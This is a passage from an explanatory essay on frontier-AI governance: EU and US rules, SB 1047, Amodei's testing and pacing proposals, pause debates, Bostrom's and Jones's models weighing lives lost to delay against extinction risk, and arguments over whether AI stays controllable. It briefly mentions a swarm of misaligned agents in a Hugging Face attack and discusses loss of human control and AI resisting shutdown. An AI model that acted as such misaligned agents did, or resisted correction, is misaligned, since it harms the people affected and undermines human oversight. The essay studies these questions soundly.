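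The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the three state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers still don't need approval before releasing a model.

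In the United States, federal testing of frontier models is officially voluntary, under a review process that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he had cancelled an earlier signing because he thought the text might hinder America's lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the review period fell from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the signed order.

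Officials have held models back by other means. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can therefore already stop some releases, but few published rules specify when it will.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

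The main federal bill on disclosure and audits is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their first draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the version they introduced in July, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

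### SB 1047

California came close to enacting a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and protect whistleblowers. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

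Hinton, Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after the legislature made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Amodei still says he has mixed feelings about the bill, because he feared that a law written so early would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers.

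Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting. He also said it might give the public a false sense of security. DeepSeek's cheap model soon lent some support to his point about cost. But regulating by setting also has a problem, because anyone can use a general model to look for software flaws, whatever setting its developer had in mind.

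Newsom asked a group of experts for advice and signed SB 53 a year later. It kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The legislature left out the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

### Liability and licences

Liability leaves a developer free to build what it likes but makes it pay for harm it carelessly causes. Buterin would rely on liability first. Amodei wants to keep it too. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also argues that lawsuits alone will not keep people safe.

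A calculation supports him. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and on purely financial grounds it would refuse to spend $2 billion a year to remove the risk. Lawsuits would also be impossible after an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to bring them.

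A licensing system acts earlier, because a developer needs permission before it releases a model or, in stricter versions, before it trains one. Altman, who heads OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Most such proposals use a compute threshold, a set number of computing operations in training. Officials can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, although the count is only a rough guide to danger.

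### Amodei's aviation-style testing regime

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes something close to a licence for AI models above a compute threshold. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants a check comparable to the one for new types of aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before airlines can fly them.

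A qualified outsider would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release only if the results showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and report incidents promptly.

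Amodei accepts Hayek's argument that regulators often know too little to make good economic decisions. He thinks this argument was a good reason to delay regulation in 2024 but no longer is, because the dangers are now specific enough to test for. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws alarmed governments. He also thinks stronger rules may become necessary if models become more like nuclear materials than aircraft.

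The comparison with aviation is weakest on measurement. Aircraft inspectors work from standards that engineers refined over decades of accidents, and AI testers have nothing comparable. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises that framework for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would assess it. Amodei's regime also depends on answers to these questions about measurement, thresholds and assessors.

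His June plan also focused on release, so a company could have trained a dangerous model and used it internally before any compulsory test. Alex Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, objected that people will survive superintelligence only if governments restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic became public in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a Politico report, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe it. Registered outside evaluators would review each large developer and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious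 injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

This is much weaker than the June proposal. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the June proposal would let officials block it for that capability alone. Under the draft, they might be unable to block it unless they could also show that somebody was about to use it that way. Going through a judge protects companies from arbitrary officials, as Amodei had asked, but it would protect them just as well if the threshold for blocking a model were lower.

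Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says this is the only federal bill that Anthropic has backed, and that people should judge the company by its lobbying. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him at length. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which seems inconsistent with the draft. Baker Botts calls the draft early and private, so Anthropic's response to a stronger bill would be better evidence of what the company wants.

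Blocking a release matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. For this reason Hinton has opposed publishing the weights of the most capable models. Amodei's list has no separate rule for open weights, but the test he proposes before release would be the last chance to stop such a model. The EU exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

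### The petition for the means to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

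They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

The signatories turned to government because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. But a company can win by racing if its rivals slow down, and it will lose by slowing down if they race, so each company races whatever it expects the others to do. To slow down together, companies need a way to check that their rivals have slowed down and a penalty for those that haven't. They also need legal protection, since competition law restricts agreements among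 rivals to hold back their products.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees that the tools are missing. It argues that the US government could require American companies to pace their work today with almost no preparation. But the signatories asked for an international effort, and such a requirement is more plausible within one country, where inspectors can enter data centres, than between the United States and China.

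The petition was popular with senior staff. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. It is weaker evidence of what the whole workforce thinks. According to a count Mowshowitz reproduces, which compares signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The rest may have disagreed with it or never seen it.

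### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, in September, Amodei asked companies to start slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

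Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Amodei puts this first because nobody could otherwise verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, have worked at Anthropic on these terms since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says their access falls short of an employee's, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

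As a second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes how such an agreement might work. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the relevant work, and other developers would learn of the result and pause similar work. They would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government help to be legal. Since laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

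The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. Amodei would keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in the meantime. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's development.

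Musk endorsed the call but added, according to Outlook India, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent misuse by customers but would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Amodei (2026) addressed this gap on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Regulators could block training and internal use too, which goes well beyond the June plan. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable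 new model to improve its successors, except for safety work. Finally, regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed set levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Amodei did not say what those levels should be.

Anthropic has adopted a smaller version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period may grow. The company has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

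Fourteen days of waiting delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can go on working with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, the delay is

14 × (1 − 1/s) days

With a model that doubles the speed of research, the company would therefore lose a week, or 45 days if the wait were 90 days. The formula makes the delay longest when the new model is a big improvement, which is when checking it matters most.

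Critics still find these periods far too short. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waits would total at most 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop.

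### Build it carefully, or don't build it now

In October 2025, Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race to it at all. He belongs to the second group. Amodei, who wants a slower pace but intends to keep building, fits the first group better, although he would reject the word "race".

That month Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. The ban would not cover other AI, including systems that find new drugs. A techno-optimist who wants cures for diseases could in principle support it, if they believed that narrower systems would find those cures.

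Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), want stricter measures. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers and do not understand what goals the resulting systems will have. They think a superintelligence would therefore very probably pursue something other than human welfare, and people would have no chance to correct the mistake. They call for an international treaty to halt the work, enforced by governments monitoring anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

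Soares also commented on the employees' petition line by line, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints. He objected to its opening claim that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or over 90%, and that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people with different beliefs about the danger could sign the same request. This explains the petition's success, but it also means that a signature doesn't show how dangerous the signer thinks AI is.

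David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand recursive self-improvement over to a system that isn't clearly aligned. Amodei might agree, but the two would disagree about how much evidence is enough to call a system aligned, and about whether a company that wants to build the system should gather that evidence.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In the November essay, he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove Amodei's first reason but leave the other two, so his answer would show how much of his opposition comes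 from concern about China.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether companies can build advanced AI safely. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in an essay that Common Dreams summarises, that scientists do not know how to reliably determine a model's potential dangers. If they are right, a testing regime would let companies carry on as before, but with official approval. If tests do catch dangerous models, regulators can stop those and let people benefit from the rest, which makes the case for a general ban much weaker. Supporters of testing can reply that even imperfect tests catch some dangers. That is a good argument unless a single missed danger could cause an existential catastrophe.

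In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Unlike the October 2025 statement, the bill includes no conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence.

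The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has improved the prospects of AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in proposals ranging from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can still veto bills, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

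## What would slowing AI down cost, and what could it save?

Marc Andreessen's manifesto makes the bluntest case against delay. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". People can at least roughly check the prediction, but the accusation of murder is weak, because murder requires an intention to kill and a legislator who asks for a safety test doesn't intend anyone to die. The accusation would also apply to Andreessen's own side if haste turned out to kill people, a possibility that Fortune (2023) raised by asking about the lives that AI could end.

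Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, people will die in each year of delay whom it would have saved. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patient who died because a drug arrived a year late, whereas the family of a patient harmed by a drug knows what to blame. Officials therefore have a reason to delay more than they should, and anyone who proposes a slower pace should explain what harm it would do.

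### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI could avert a share *a* of all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so delaying AI by a year would lead to the deaths of 0.76% × *a* of the people now alive. But the delay might also make it less likely that AI kills everyone. Expected deaths would stay the same if the delay lowered that chance by 0.76 × *a* percentage points.

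| Share of deaths AI could avert (*a*) | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Fall in the chance of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.076 percentage points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |

The losses from delay are enormous, but a small drop in the risk of extinction would offset them, because extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Anthropic has delayed its next main training run by six weeks. If that delayed all of AI's benefits by six weeks and *a* were 10%, lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points would offset the losses.

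Long delays are harder to justify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, and concedes that this would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities. With *a* at 50%, a 20-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the treaty to remove nearly all of it could accept that. With *a* at 100%, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 15 points, which is more than the entire 10% risk.

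Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay look less harmful. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people who die in a given year are old. If those whom AI saved gained ten years each on average, the break-even figure for *a* = 100% would fall to a quarter of its value, or 0.19 points. If AI could stop ageing, the figure would return to roughly 0.76, because people who died during the delay and people killed in a catastrophe would both lose centuries of life.

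The calculation also assumes that delay makes AI safer. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra year, people would die waiting and the danger would be just as large. If a more careless developer took the lead in the meantime, the delay would increase the danger as well as the deaths from waiting.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what follows if those possible lives count as much as present ones. He began with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling them. Counting digital minds as well raises the loss to about 10^29 lives per second.

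Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he reasoned, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades, so on this view almost any safety measure that works is worth the wait.

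Many people reject the premise, because someone who is never born has no life to lose. They may hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which we should care about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view makes speed much more important, because humanity's survival isn't enough if everyone now alive dies of old age before the technology arrives. Governments mostly act as if they held a view like this, since they rarely spend much on people who might live in a thousand years.

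### Surgery or Russian roulette

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works through the person-affecting view in detail. He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He objects to critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a healthy person has no reason to play that game.

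He starts by comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

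(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would put the limit at one in three. The comparison also adds up years without regard to who gets them. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% 1,400 years each would pass too, because the average would be 42 years. A launch could therefore raise average life expectancy and still be an atrocity. The surgery comparison has a related weakness, because a patient consents to the operation, while most of the 8.2 billion people a launch would put at risk have no say in it.

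Few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to favour building it after a very long delay. His next model therefore lets people wait while safety researchers reduce the danger. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

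*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. It balances the people who die while waiting against those whom a safer launch would save. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait is about eight months. From 50% it is about nine years, and from 5% it is zero. Very fast safety progress makes for a short wait because researchers soon finish the work, and very slow progress often does too, because waiting achieves so little.

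The simple model's published settings make these waits too short for the world's actual population. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so that the average remaining life is 40 years. But only about 0.76% of people die each year now, since most people are young. Using 0.76% in his formula raises the best wait in the 20% example from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will climb as they age, but even a rate of 1% gives a best wait of more than eight years.

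The death rate matters less in Bostrom's fuller model. In it, he values each future year 3% less than the one before and allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few people, for example, would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He also assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and that progress slows after a year or so, when they have solved the easier problems. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Even if almost nobody died while waiting, it would not be dramatically longer unless people discounted the future less and the remaining risk was high.

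Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. Dario Amodei reasons similarly that a pause would have achieved little in 2023 but would be valuable now. Such a pause would be difficult because developers would have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are currently only a few months long.

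He lists many ways a longer, compulsory pause could go wrong. Work might move to less cooperative countries or to military programmes exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a jump in capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Any of these outcomes would reduce the safety gained for every life lost to waiting.

Olle Häggström, who criticised Amodei's 14-day waits, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection doesn't depend on future generations, since he is 58 and writes that the race to superintelligence threatens his own chances of living to 65. Under Bostrom's reasoning, older people have more to gain from haste than the young, but only if people can survive it, and Häggström doubts that they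 can. In a note on the paper's forum version, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his numbers and explains that he left out the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk. He had found that consideration decisive in 2003.

### How much is more wealth worth?

AI might make people richer as well as healthier. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction that wealth would justify. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* but brings a probability *δ* of ending humanity. Society should continue until consumption reaches the level *c*\* at which

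*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. Suppose AI raises growth (*g*) to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk (*δ*). Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough for *v* to rise from 6 to 10.

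How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, the acceptable risk is only 2%.

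The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With Jones's numbers for *γ* = 2, an average American today has 6 units of wellbeing and could never have more than 7, even with infinite wealth. Risking all 6 units to gain at most one more makes sense only if the risk is small.

The results are also very sensitive to the risk. If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both figures to illustrate the trade-off. Nobody knows whether the true risk is closer to 1% or 2%, so people can't use his first model to decide whether to proceed.

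Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when the AI is launched. It also allows for a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite, and for AI that halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100. The table gives the highest chance of extinction he finds worth accepting in each case.

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
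|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk of extinction, but halving the death rate raises it a great deal. Longer life loses value more slowly than extra money does, and it directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. This strengthens the techno-optimist case in medicine but weakens it almost everywhere else. Cheaper goods and faster growth, which Andreessen emphasises, justify very little risk of extinction in a country that is already rich.

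By the same reasoning, people in different circumstances should want AI to advance at different speeds. People with very low incomes gain much more from growth, so Jones expects them to accept bigger gambles than rich people would. Bostrom makes a similar point about people who are old or ill. A healthy legislator in a wealthy country may therefore prefer a longer delay than many of the people the delay would affect.

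Giving the distant future more weight doesn't always favour caution in Jones's model. It lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, since all later generations would live longer too. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) because the two compare different choices. Jones asks whether to launch AI now or never, so not launching gives up longer lives forever, whereas in Bostrom's argument humanity can wait and still gain nearly all the benefits later.

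Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include that option. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, which had selected a choice that was better than similar ones instead of the best one overall. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### What the extra time buys

Everything so far depends on how much safer a delay would make AI, and nobody has measured that. The economist Gan focuses on this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and distinguishes two sources of danger: running a model of a given capability is dangerous every month, and each move to a more capable model is dangerous too. Slower development alone adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. It reduces the total only if researchers use the time to make later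 models safer.

Gan works through a scenario in which a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1% and, in case a rival takes the lead, to delay no stage of development by more than a year. By the end of the scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the risk limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of a company's computing power, that would take them at least 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

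A company can keep both promises by doing the safety research first. In the scenario, its computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers get no services for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version needs seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of that value.

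These figures are only as reliable as the scenario, which uses judgements by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Many people would consider a 75% risk far too high, but a smaller risk could still justify delay. Suppose the starting risk were 1% and a year of research cut it in the same proportion, to about 0.11%. That fall of 0.89 percentage points would exceed the 0.76 points needed to break even, assuming AI could avert every death on Earth. If the research barely reduced the risk, even a very high starting risk wouldn't justify the wait. People who argue about the size of the danger may therefore be neglecting how much researchers could achieve in an extra year, which is equally important.

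Society can also make AI safer by spending money instead of slowing down. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of national output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions are mostly scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

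Spending money on safety research can slow AI development, because the research uses chips and engineers that companies could otherwise use to build better models. But a government could pay for more chips and engineers. Jones's result gives techno-optimists a reason to support some safety measures even if they reject every proposal to slow down.

### Would a delay really cost those lives?

In the break-even example, *a* is the share of deaths that AI could avert, but it should count only the deaths that the delayed systems would avert. If models that already exist, or narrow ones built for medicine, could prevent 8% of deaths and frontier models would raise that to 10%, then *a* is 2% for a slowdown of frontier models. Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine, and the October 2025 statement against superintelligence does not cover such systems.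 But Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on general systems that can do the work of the best scientists, and nobody has shown that narrow tools could match that.

Narrow AI could also change how long it makes sense to wait for AGI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, a therapy will cut age-related decline by 90%. Postponing AGI by 50 years might then be reasonable, because it would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. He thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

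Before a new treatment can save many lives, it has to pass clinical trials, be manufactured and reach patients. Bostrom expects these steps to keep AI systems just short of AGI from reducing deaths quickly. Yet in his main models the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence arrives, so the models probably overestimate how many lives would be lost with each year of waiting.

Delay can still do harm even when drug trials are slow. If every drug takes ten years to reach patients, a drug discovered a year later arrives a year later. The delay does little harm only if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, because new candidates would have had to wait anyway. In that case, the quickest way to save lives would be to run more trials, or better ones, which Andreessen, Amodei and people who want to pause frontier AI could all support.

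Many safety measures cause little or no delay. A company can publish its safety policy, protect whistleblowers and report incidents while it continues to train its next model. Testing takes longer, but it can save time. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they run a test each time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. But they improve the expected outcome, because developers launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after a series of failures. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge will act on the results.

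## Will advanced AI stay under human control without special measures?

Delaying AI can save lives only if AI would be dangerous without the delay, and many techno-optimists doubt that it would be. They expect people to control advanced AI much as they control other machines, by giving it a job and switching it off if it does the job badly. AI is under control in this sense if it keeps to the limits people set, and people can correct it or shut it down when it doesn't.

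### Machines without instincts

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a well-known version of the optimists' argument in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. People want to survive and to dominate rivals because ancestors without those drives left fewer descendants. AI didn't evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador argued that it has no survival instinct or urge to dominate. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to.

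According to Big Think, the psychologist Steven Pinker believes that people who fear a hostile superintelligence are projecting an alpha male's way of thinking onto it. Human Progress, a website devoted to good news about technology and living standards, argues that real AIs don't fear being switched off, unlike film computers such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, which fight to stay on.

Marc Andreessen, who compares AI to a toaster, also expects its owners to keep it under control. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him describing AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". People do build, own and use AI, but whether they will continue to control it is disputed. Owners can lose control of software for a while, as when a faulty trading program lost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012.

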